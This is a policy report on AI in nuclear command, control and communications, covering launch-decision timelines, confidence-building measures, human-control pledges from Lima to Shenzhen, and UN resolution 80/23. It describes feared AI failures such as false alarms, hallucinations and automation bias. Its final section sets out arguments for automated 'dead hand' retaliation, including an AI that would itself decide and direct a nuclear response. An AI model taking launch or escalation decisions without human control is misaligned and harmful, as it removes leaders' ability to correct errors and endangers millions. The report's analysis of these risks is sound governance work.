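# Confidence-building measures and governance options for reducing AI-related nuclear risk

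## How nuclear command works, where AI enters it, and what a confidence-building measure is

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Each needs to detect an attack, inform its leaders and send their orders to its nuclear forces. The people, sensors, networks and procedures that do this make up a state's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Some of these states are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learns patterns from data, to NC3 or the military systems around it. AI-related nuclear risk is the added chance of nuclear use that comes from such software or from a rival's fear of it.

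Governments and researchers have proposed ways to lower that risk that don't require states to agree to cut their arsenals first. Many of these are confidence-building measures (CBMs), arrangements that reduce mistrust or misunderstanding between states through communication, transparency or rules of behaviour. Whether a given measure would help depends on which part of the nuclear command system it affects, so this section describes that system first.

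### From a sensor to a launch

The American chain is the easiest to follow because the US government publishes a good deal about it. It is also large, with more than 100 separate NC3 systems owned by the US Air Force alone, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* by Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general.

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, an expert on US command and control, sets out the steps that would follow if Russia fired missiles at the United States. The times he gives for each step are his own estimates, not official figures.

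About a minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of the rising missiles and transmit the data to several warning centres at once. By the fourth minute, the warning teams must rate their confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America as none, medium or high. If the rating is medium or high, staff notify the president over the next five minutes and connect whichever advisers they can reach to a telephone or video conference. The head of US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, then has about a minute to describe the threat, explain the response options and their consequences, and recommend one.

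The president deliberates from roughly minute 10 to minute 17. During that time, ground radars pick up the missiles, between minutes 10 and 15. The radars work on a different principle from the satellites, so they offer an independent check.

At about minute 17, the president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to execute, and the officers there demand a code that proves the president's identity. They write a launch order about half the length of a tweet and send it to missile crews, submarines and bombers by minute 20. The crews compare the order's authentication codes with codes they hold, then target and unlock the missiles. Land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

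The US president has sole authority to order nuclear use, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Officers may question whether an order is legal, but the primer describes consultation and a changed order as more likely results than refusal. According to Blair, whom the primer cites, the order cannot be reversed once it has gone out.

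This sequence describes launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to retaliate once its sensors report incoming missiles and before any has landed. States adopt it because land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, where an attacker can destroy them. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) include a 1968 history of the US bomber and missile command, which suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. The documents also show that the posture entered the US war plan and official policy on using nuclear weapons under presidents Carter and Reagan.

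Estimates of how much time the president would have to decide vary widely. The Congressional Research Service estimates less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Blair's timeline leaves about seven. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's interactive timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives two to three minutes at best. Much of the difference probably comes from how long each analyst allows for ruling out a false alarm and for getting the missiles out of their silos. All three assume a flight of about 30 minutes from Russian territory. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half that time, before the president makes a decision in Blair's timeline.

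Launch on warning is optional. A president could wait, because bombers can take off early and submarines at sea might survive an attack. Defenders of the option add that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack, and that being able to respond either promptly or later strengthens deterrence. Critics answer that the United States received false warnings several times during the Cold War, and that a president who cannot launch in haste would always have time to get better information.

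In India, only the Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use, according to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In China, authority rests with the Central Military Commission, whose orders would most likely go straight to the launch units. Both states promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which in principle allows them to wait out an attack before responding. China may be giving up some of that leeway. The US Defense Department stated in 2024 that China was shifting towards launch on warning, according to Wikipedia's *Launch on warning*, and China's own white paper of November 2025 lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is building.

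The best-known test of a warning chain took place in the Soviet Union in 1983. The country was running a satellite warning system named Oko, which was meant to provide a few extra minutes for deciding whether to react (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). Shortly after midnight on 26 September, in a bunker near Moscow, the system signalled the launch of one American missile and then of four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass the warning up the chain. The alarm came at a bad time, as RFE/RL notes that Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Petrov decided that the alarm was false and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

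Petrov later explained, according to Physics Today, that a real American first strike would have come as a barrage, and that five missiles were far too few to cripple the Soviet Union. He also doubted the satellite technology. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable and which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm was the idea he already had of what a nuclear war would look like, not anything in the satellite data. A programmer could have written a rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, but only by thinking of the case beforehand. Still, a single incident is limited evidence. Petrov did not have the authority to retaliate, his superiors might have caught the error themselves, and an equally sceptical officer could one day dismiss a real attack. But he doubted one instrument and was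 willing to wait for another, which a chain that forwarded alarms automatically would not have done.

### Where AI is in use, and where people only expect it

Specialists disagree on whether AI is already in NC3. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Six months later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, treated it as fact that AI was already in components of NC3.

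Part of this disagreement is about what counts as NC3. Software that sorts satellite images for military planners falls outside a narrow definition but inside a broad one. Shanahan's statement is still hard to defend as a claim about intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. In the longer extract in Saalman, he is looking for ways to adopt AI in "the nuclear systems architecture", which amounts to a plan, though not yet a working system.

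In a background paper for the roundtable, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorted possible uses of AI by function and risk. The table arranges his account of the United States along the chain, with additions from Saalman and Shanahan.

| Part of the chain | In use | Planned or proposed | Feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and warning | Highly automated processing of infrared and radar data | Combining sensor data with records of past launches and intelligence on an enemy's readiness | A false alarm that AI produces or passes on |
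| Targeting and war plans | Machine learning for the first sorting of satellite images, on which much US targeting rests | Faster drafting of new attack options during a crisis | Options that arrive faster than leaders can weigh them |
| Conference and decision | No public evidence of use | AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions, in Cotton's words | Advice that leaders cannot question in the time they have |
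| Order and launch | No public evidence of use | Finding working communication routes after an attack; reassigning targets when a missile fails | Launch without a human decision |
| Upkeep of weapons and forces | OpenAI models at the US national laboratories | Predicting which parts will fail; updating cryptographic keys | Little, on Long's assessment |

Nuclear warning computers can process radar data automatically using fixed rules that engineers wrote decades ago. This automation is not AI in the sense of software that learns, but people who say AI "already" runs nuclear warning often confuse the two.

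Long describes how AI could enter the conference and the decision gradually, with no obvious place to stop. A US president in a nuclear crisis has a paper binder of reference material, the Black Book. Moving the same pages to a tablet would probably change little. Later versions could add three-dimensional displays, then links to other databases, then a program that predicts what information the president is looking for, and finally one that recommends courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks. Each step looks reasonable after the one before, but Long thinks each probably adds risk, because researchers still understand little about how human judgement works alongside advanced AI.

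There is a partial precedent for launch without a human decision that predates modern AI. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that would enable a nuclear launch with no further action by the leadership once someone had activated it and certain conditions held. Long attributes this to politics, since Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate authority to them. A present-day leader with the same worries might find AI attractive for the same reason. This argument concerns motive, and Long offers no evidence that any government is building such a system.

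Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work was continuing in some areas, such as NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in recent operations in Iran. This fits the table fairly well. Conventional forces and intelligence services are adopting AI fastest, and a president would also see their output in a nuclear crisis.

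Saalman found a long list of Chinese weapons and projects linked to AI, some based on reported work and others on inference. Among the reported work, a state missile manufacturer began research in 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning and on combining data from several radars. A military academy has reportedly used AI to predict the path of hypersonic weapons, and in 2020 a branch of the armed forces reportedly ordered an AI platform for early warning of cyberattacks. The inferences include that AI "would" improve the precision of the DF-26 missile and that the H-6N and H-20 bombers "may" have some level of AI in them. China's public discussions of AI do not mention its submarine-launched missiles. None of these entries shows that AI is used in China's nuclear command itself, and much of what outsiders know about that command comes from secondary sources.

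India has disclosed even less. Saalman reports signs that it uses AI in manufacturing nuclear-capable missiles, such as the Agni, and in the system that manages machinery aboard new warships, including nuclear vessels. Official documents mostly avoid the subject. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the United Nations have refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman.

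SIPRI judges in its 2026 yearbook that AI in nuclear command across the nuclear-armed states is probably limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, according to a June report in The News (2026). This seems the safest summary of the public record, but it reflects only what outsiders can see, and states are most secretive about the areas where AI would matter most.

### Three routes from AI to nuclear use

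Most specialists worry more about AI's indirect effects than about a machine that launches missiles by itself, which is the danger most people think of and one that governments find relatively easy to renounce. SIPRI (2025) stresses that AI can influence nuclear escalation even when it is not part of a nuclear weapon system.

AI may give decision-makers wrong information. A model can misread sensor data, much as Oko's satellites misread clouds, and the error can spread to other systems that use its output. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Shanahan's examples are fabricated audio or video of a leader speaking during a crisis, and disinformation, written with a large language model (LLM), that distorts the signs from which analysts infer an attack. US agencies are already trying out LLMs, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text and analysis. An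 analyst might use one for an ordinary assessment, a colleague might include that assessment in a nuclear briefing, and nobody at the briefing would know that AI had shaped it. SIPRI adds that a recommendation whose grounds nobody can inspect may push a leader towards acting, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes a timely correction less likely.

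Long is less worried about warning systems, and expects the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with the risk in the existing semi-automated process. He may be right, but he gives no error rates for either, and there is no data from real nuclear missile attacks to test them on. A Chinese academic whom Saalman cites goes further, arguing that AI would make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. Both sides of this dispute rely mostly on analogy.

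AI could also raise nuclear risk by speeding up conventional war, which would give leaders under attack less time to work out what is happening. If strikes knock out several of their radars within minutes, the attacker may only want to protect its aircraft, or it may be starting a nuclear attack, and the defenders have to find out which before their next decision. One panellist at the roundtable defended slowness for this reason, arguing that delay leaves room for diplomacy and restraint.

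AI might also give a president more time to decide. An Institute for Defense Analyses study of how to relieve the time pressure on a US president lists better warning sensors, quicker assessment after an attack, and better tools for presenting critical information. But if a computer saves three minutes of analysis, the president gains those minutes only if the procedure reserves them for deliberation. Planners could instead shorten the deadline, or a faster attack by the other side could use up the time saved.

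The last route begins with fear of losing second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. This capability depends heavily on submarines and mobile missile launchers that an enemy cannot find. AI is good at searching large volumes of sensor data for faint patterns. If it helped an enemy find those forces, their owner might feel pressure in a crisis to use them before losing them, and the enemy might be tempted to strike while it could.

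The tracking could do damage without working perfectly, or perhaps without working at all. In 2018, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that AI would do enough damage merely by making retaliation less credible, according to Saalman's summary of their report. They described Chinese and Russian concern that the United States would learn to track mobile launchers, and predicted an arms race that might drive states to deploy unsafe AI. Americans worry about their own forces too. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors threatened US missile submarines, and suggested new nuclear-armed mobile land-based missiles as one possible remedy.

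Chen and Zhu thought the problem might be solvable. A state can harden its silos or deceive or attack the enemy's sensors, and better reconnaissance may even reassure governments that cannot otherwise guess each other's intentions. But an attack on sensors looks a lot like preparation for a worse attack, and they conceded that the competition could end in accidental escalation. Because the worry is about conventional sensors and the software that reads their data, a promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions, like the one the US and Chinese presidents made in November 2024, does not address it.

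### What a confidence-building measure is

According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, the term "confidence-building measure" (CBM) entered diplomacy at the Helsinki conference on European security in 1975. Thirty-five states agreed to exchange information about military activities, notify each other of them, and let observers attend. An army that announces an exercise in advance can still hold it, but its neighbours have less reason to mistake it for an invasion. In 2013, UN experts who applied the idea to outer space divided CBMs into those that deal with a state's capabilities and those that deal with its behaviour.

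Arms limitation, by contrast, restricts the weapons themselves, usually through a binding treaty with some means of checking compliance. CBMs are voluntary and generally non-binding, which makes them easier to accept but also easier to abandon. Puscas lists the common failures: states carry out only the parts that suit them, use the measures to deceive, or change course after a change of government. CBMs do not remove the causes of a conflict, and she says they cannot replace treaties.

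A CBM is harder to distinguish from unilateral restraint, because a CBM can itself be unilateral. The difference lies in what the other side learns. A state that quietly keeps machine learning out of its warning system may prevent an accident, but rivals who don't know about the decision will go on fearing the system. If the state announces the decision and gives them some reason to believe it, the same restraint starts to build confidence.

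CBMs are drawing attention partly because a stronger instrument, New START, has lapsed. The 2010 treaty, which limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to Defence Industry Europe's account of the SIPRI yearbook. The United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, and Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes AI as arriving in the middle of this.

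Proposals for AI and nuclear weapons come in six main kinds, and not all of them are CBMs in the strict sense:

- pledges that humans will decide on nuclear use;
- technical and organisational safeguards that a state adopts for its own systems, which build confidence abroad only if others hear of them;
- exchanges of information on doctrine, definitions, tests and incidents;
- crisis channels, through which leaders or officers can ask about an alarm before acting on it;
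- rules of conduct for forces that operate near each other, or near each other's nuclear systems;
- verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement.

SIPRI finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control", "meaningful human control" or a "human in the loop", so two governments can sign the same pledge but expect different things of each other.

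## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This pledge is the simplest of the proposed measures because a government can make it in one sentence, without changing any equipment or admitting inspectors. Some pledges cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information a leader receives beforehand.

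### What the first pledges covered

Britain made an early version of this pledge in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, saying it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. A month later, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most states renounced nuclear weapons. They pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a policy statement that each recent administration has written anew, makes much the same commitment but uses the phrase "in the loop" instead of "control".

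The three-power wording requires human involvement in "informing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, as well as in the decision itself. Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and reports an attack, and the president then orders retaliation. A person has made the decision, but the wording also requires a person to be involved in producing the report. It doesn't specify what that person must do. An analyst who examines the raw data is involved, and so, arguably, is one who only reads out the program's conclusion. Each government also judges for itself which actions are "critical".

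US Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed a law in April 2023 that would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 contains a milder provision, a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The statement carries no penalty and is more about executing a decision than informing one.

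Meanwhile, American officials were urging China and Russia to make a similar promise. China did so on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no document, and each government published its own account of the meeting.

The Lima sentence is narrower than the one the Western powers had used two years earlier. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps that inform it, so a Chinese or American warning system could run entirely on AI without breaking the pledge, provided a person gave the order. Accepting the narrower wording to get China on record was probably a reasonable trade for the United States, since China discloses little about its nuclear command and might not have accepted wording that raised questions about its sensors.

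### The Shenzhen meetings of November 2026

The terms of the next US–Chinese understanding are less clear. Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report of what Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told the television channel CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

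On this account, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima one because it extends to conventional war. That could matter a good deal, since a nuclear crisis may well begin with a conventional strike. But it is also looser, because being "involved" in a decision is less than controlling it. Nobody has said what makes a military action "major", so an air-defence battery that shoots down aircraft on its own might or might not count. A nuclear launch is surely a major action, though none of Bessent's quoted words on military AI mention nuclear weapons. The understanding seems not to cover AI that warns of an attack, since a warning is not an action.

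The meaning of "super intelligence" is also unclear. Reuters treats it as another word for AI, and Bessent probably meant it that way. But a literal reading would exclude the ordinary pattern-recognition software that armed forces are most likely to put into a warning system.

The Reuters report contains no Chinese wording to compare with Bessent's. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi that day as saying, "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and reported that he called on states to adhere to the NPT and maintain strategic stability, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Straits Times. Those remarks do not mention AI. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026),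 published nine days after the meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them an early chance to put something in writing.

Xi made his remarks just before a three-way meeting with Trump and Vladimir Putin, the first of its kind. Trump said that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use. Putin spoke of a joint responsibility for peace. The Straits Times reports no joint text from the meeting, and none of the remarks on nuclear weapons that it quotes mentions AI. Xi and Trump had each accepted some version of the principle by then, so Russia missed an opportunity to join them.

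### Resolution 80/23, clause by clause

States without nuclear weapons have tried to turn these scattered promises into a general rule. Mexico led the effort at the United Nations. The UN's record of the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other first sponsors. Mexico's delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that consultations had begun in July and that the text would create no new body and cost nothing (UN transcript, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

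The full General Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Some accounts instead give the result of the earlier First Committee vote, which Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reported as 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) dates the committee vote to 6 November. But the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) shows that delegates were already explaining how they had voted on 3 November, so 31 October is more likely.

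The preamble to the UN General Assembly's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), says that only eliminating nuclear weapons can guarantee that they are never used, and that measures to reduce risk are no substitute for disarmament. It warns that AI could weaken human control, distort the setting in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time they have to make them. AI could also malfunction, be hacked or produce "hallucinations" (confident but false output), and any of these might lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use.

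Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about malfunctions. Its delegate thought the drafters had confused faults found in any computer with those specific to AI, and had perhaps exaggerated how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident. The criticism seems fair, because a hacker can break into a warning computer whether or not it uses AI.

The preamble then quotes existing promises. The Assembly took note of the Lima sentence and urged "other similar explicit declarations". It also took note of the wording on "informing and executing", but credited it only to France and Britain, although the United States had co-signed it in 2022. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not on the list. A last paragraph mentions that AI might help to verify disarmament.

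Four operative paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. This covers the whole system, from sensors to launch orders, and so goes much further than the Lima sentence.
2. It "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies which affirm this control and put it into operation. Under those policies, such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments should also report on how they carry the policies out, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon states" means only China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, so the other four nuclear-armed states could argue that the request does not apply to them.
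3. It "stresses the urgent need" for common understandings, confidence-building measures and other steps, and leaves the work to existing disarmament forums, with no deadline.
4. It "decides" to put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

None of the four paragraphs defines "human control" or "oversight". The second comes closest, because it specifically rules out a machine beginning the decision itself. It is also the most useful of the four for confidence-building, since a rival learns more from a published account of how a state controls its weapons than from an assurance that it does.

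### How the nuclear-armed states voted

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The UN's press release on the vote lists these nine states but not those that abstained. China, India and Pakistan were among the abstentions, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute that links to the voting record.

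Before the committee vote, Russia's delegate argued that AI in nuclear command should be discussed as part of wider talks on strategic stability, held mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. He also called the initiative premature. He said that states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, and that without one any commitment would be "speculative" and open to many interpretations.

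States have found it hard to agree on language about human control. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive harm. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that states still disagree about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The United States denies that such control is an existing legal requirement, while India and Israel ask whether it would apply to a weapon's design as well as its use.

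But the same talks also weaken Russia's case. The participants, including Russia, long ago agreed by consensus that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They agreed on this without a finished definition of an autonomous weapon. Responsibility requires less than control, since a general can be responsible for something he did not control. Still, if states could agree on responsibility without that definition, Russia could presumably affirm that no machine will order a nuclear launch. Its published nuclear doctrine already reserves the decision to the president.

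Britain, France and the United States voted against the text even though it was built partly on their own promise. France delivered a joint statement explaining why. According to Mennesson and Harjani's summary, the three states could not support a text that ignored how AI might improve nuclear command. This describes the resolution accurately. Its only paragraph favourable to AI concerns disarmament, and nothing in the text mentions that AI might catch a false alarm.

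But several other governments made the same complaint and did not vote no. Australia wanted more balance but voted in favour because it thought the resolution sent "an important demand signal" to nuclear-armed states. Switzerland wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of war, and also voted yes. Japan abstained. The complaint about missing benefits therefore doesn't fully explain the three votes against. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The text supports this reading, since a government that had voted for it would have faced questions every year about whether it had published its policy and what "operationalizing" human control involved.

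The United States also opposed the nuclear text because the Trump administration objects to UN involvement in military AI more generally, a reason Britain and France apparently did not share. On the same day, the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted by 167 to 5. Klare reports that it argued the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Britain and France were not among the five opponents.

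China only abstained, though its reasoning was similar to that of the Western powers, according to Mennesson and Harjani. Pakistan objected that the resolution left out AI risks beyond nuclear command and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose about them. The second objection has some merit for a smaller nuclear power, which may rely on secrecy to protect its arsenal. In a committee speech, India's delegate explained the country's votes on several other nuclear drafts but did not mention this one.

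Egypt, a supporter, had the opposite complaint, that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition in search of agreement, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back" anyway. Mexico's concessions may have won votes among non-nuclear states, as Switzerland suggested, but they won over none of the governments whose behaviour the resolution addressed.

### What other conferences said

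The NPT's 2026 review conference was an obvious place to continue, because all five recognised nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty. It ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). According to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), it also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

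A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both joined its first, rather general call to action. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the 2022 wording on human control and involvement. About 60 states endorsed it, including the United States. China did not, though it accepted the narrower Lima sentence two months later. At the third summit, held in February 2026 after a postponement, neither the United States nor China joined the closing declaration. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

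The United States also promoted its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version, from February 2023, included the sentence on human control of nuclear decisions, but the version that the United States opened for endorsement that November left it out. More than 50 states have since joined the declaration, but joining does not commit them to anything about nuclear weapons.

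In June 2026, the UN held three days of informal talks in Geneva on military AI, as the broader resolution had called for. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions. They considered options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected anything binding, and the United States did not attend. In the First Committee that autumn, US delegates said the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik, while the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called for human control.

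Resolution 80/23 had reserved a place on the agenda of that session, so its sponsors could have proposed a successor. Neither the Jiji Press report nor the PressAfrik report mentions a successor. The Japan-led disarmament resolution that Jiji describes passed the committee by 150 votes to seven.

The most recent statement comes from states that reject nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021, ended their first review conference by calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They also warned about AI in early-warning systems, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. This addition is useful because the Lima sentence leaves out early warning. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

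The table lists the main commitments and appeals in order of date.

| Who | When | What they said | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | Unilateral statement |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | July 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Joint paper |
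| United States | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | Unilateral statement |
| About 60 states at the Seoul REAIM summit, not including China | September 2024 | The 2022 three-power wording | Joint declaration, non-binding |
| China and United States | 16 November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Parallel statements |
| US Congress | December 2024 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision | Statement of policy in a statute |
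| UN General Assembly, with no nuclear-armed state in favour | 1 December 2025 | Human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems | Resolution, non-binding |
| China and United States | 19 November 2026 | No autonomy for "major military actions", on Bessent's account | Spoken understanding |
| 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty | 4 December 2026 | Nuclear-armed states should ensure human control | Conference declaration |

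### Which legal form suits the promise

A unilateral statement is the quickest kind of pledge to make, because a government needs nobody's consent and can fit the wording to its own procedures. The government can withdraw it just as quickly. Such statements can be binding under international law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the ruling depended on France's intention to be bound, and the pledges on human control read more like descriptions of existing policy.

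Parallel statements, such as those from Lima, spare the two sides from negotiating a signed document. If the wording is identical, they are still worth more than two separate promises, because each leader has heard the other accept the same words. The General Assembly could quote a single sentence after Lima and attribute it to both countries. For Shenzhen, outsiders have a Treasury secretary's television interview, from which a Chinese officer could not learn what his government had accepted.

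In a joint declaration, all parties endorse a single text. The best-known example is from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Xi repeated the sentence in Shenzhen in 2026. The declaration was not binding, but its continued use suggests that a short, plain statement from leaders can outlast the governments that first agreed to it. Repeating such a statement is still much easier than changing a weapon system to comply with it.

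The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 over the objections of the states it concerns. It has little influence over them because they opposed it and because the Assembly can only recommend in such matters, even when it uses the verb "demands". ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian commentary, calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry between states and uneven commitments. The resolution is useful mainly because the agenda item gives other governments an occasion to ask questions.

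A treaty would bind its parties and could include definitions, reporting duties and a withdrawal procedure. It would also be slow, because the US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, Russia opposes any binding rules on military AI, and negotiators would have to define "human control", which the autonomous-weapons talks have not managed to do. A treaty is also most useful when the parties can verify each other's compliance, and nobody yet knows how to do that well for software inside a nuclear command system.

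Better wording would strengthen this pledge more than legal force would. A non-binding declaration by China, Russia and the United States that covered the information used to make launch decisions, as well as the decisions themselves, would do more than a treaty that repeated the Lima sentence. It would still not settle what a person must be able to see, question and refuse in order to be in control, which the next section discusses.

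### The case for automated retaliation

All these pledges are based on the view that letting a machine launch nuclear weapons would be a mistake. A few strategists disagree, at least for cases where an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut them off. They argue that an enemy may be tempted to destroy the command system first if it believes this would prevent retaliation, and that a system able to retaliate anyway removes that temptation.

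The Soviet Union built Perimetr on this reasoning. According to *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the journalist David Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. They instead built a system that the leadership would switch on during a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether its links to the military command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, the decision to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimetr still existed.

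One argument for Perimetr is that it could make a leader more patient. A leader who fears losing everything in the first strike has a strong reason to launch on warning. If retaliation is certain in any case, that leader can wait to see whether missiles land. On this view, the system protects against false alarms because it reduces the pressure on the people judging them.

In War on the Rocks in 2019, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact so much that a president might have no time to decide how to respond. They said the United States should therefore consider an AI-based system, with responses set in advance, that would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces.

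Although people call both systems a "dead hand", they would fail in different ways. Perimetr launches only after nuclear explosions, so the 1983 false alarm that Stanislav Petrov doubted, which was caused by sunlight on clouds, would not have triggered it. The American proposal is meant to respond before missiles land, so it would have to act on warning, and the same false alarm might have been enough to start a war. The argument that a dead hand allows leaders to be patient does not apply to the American proposal either, because the system would fire before impact.

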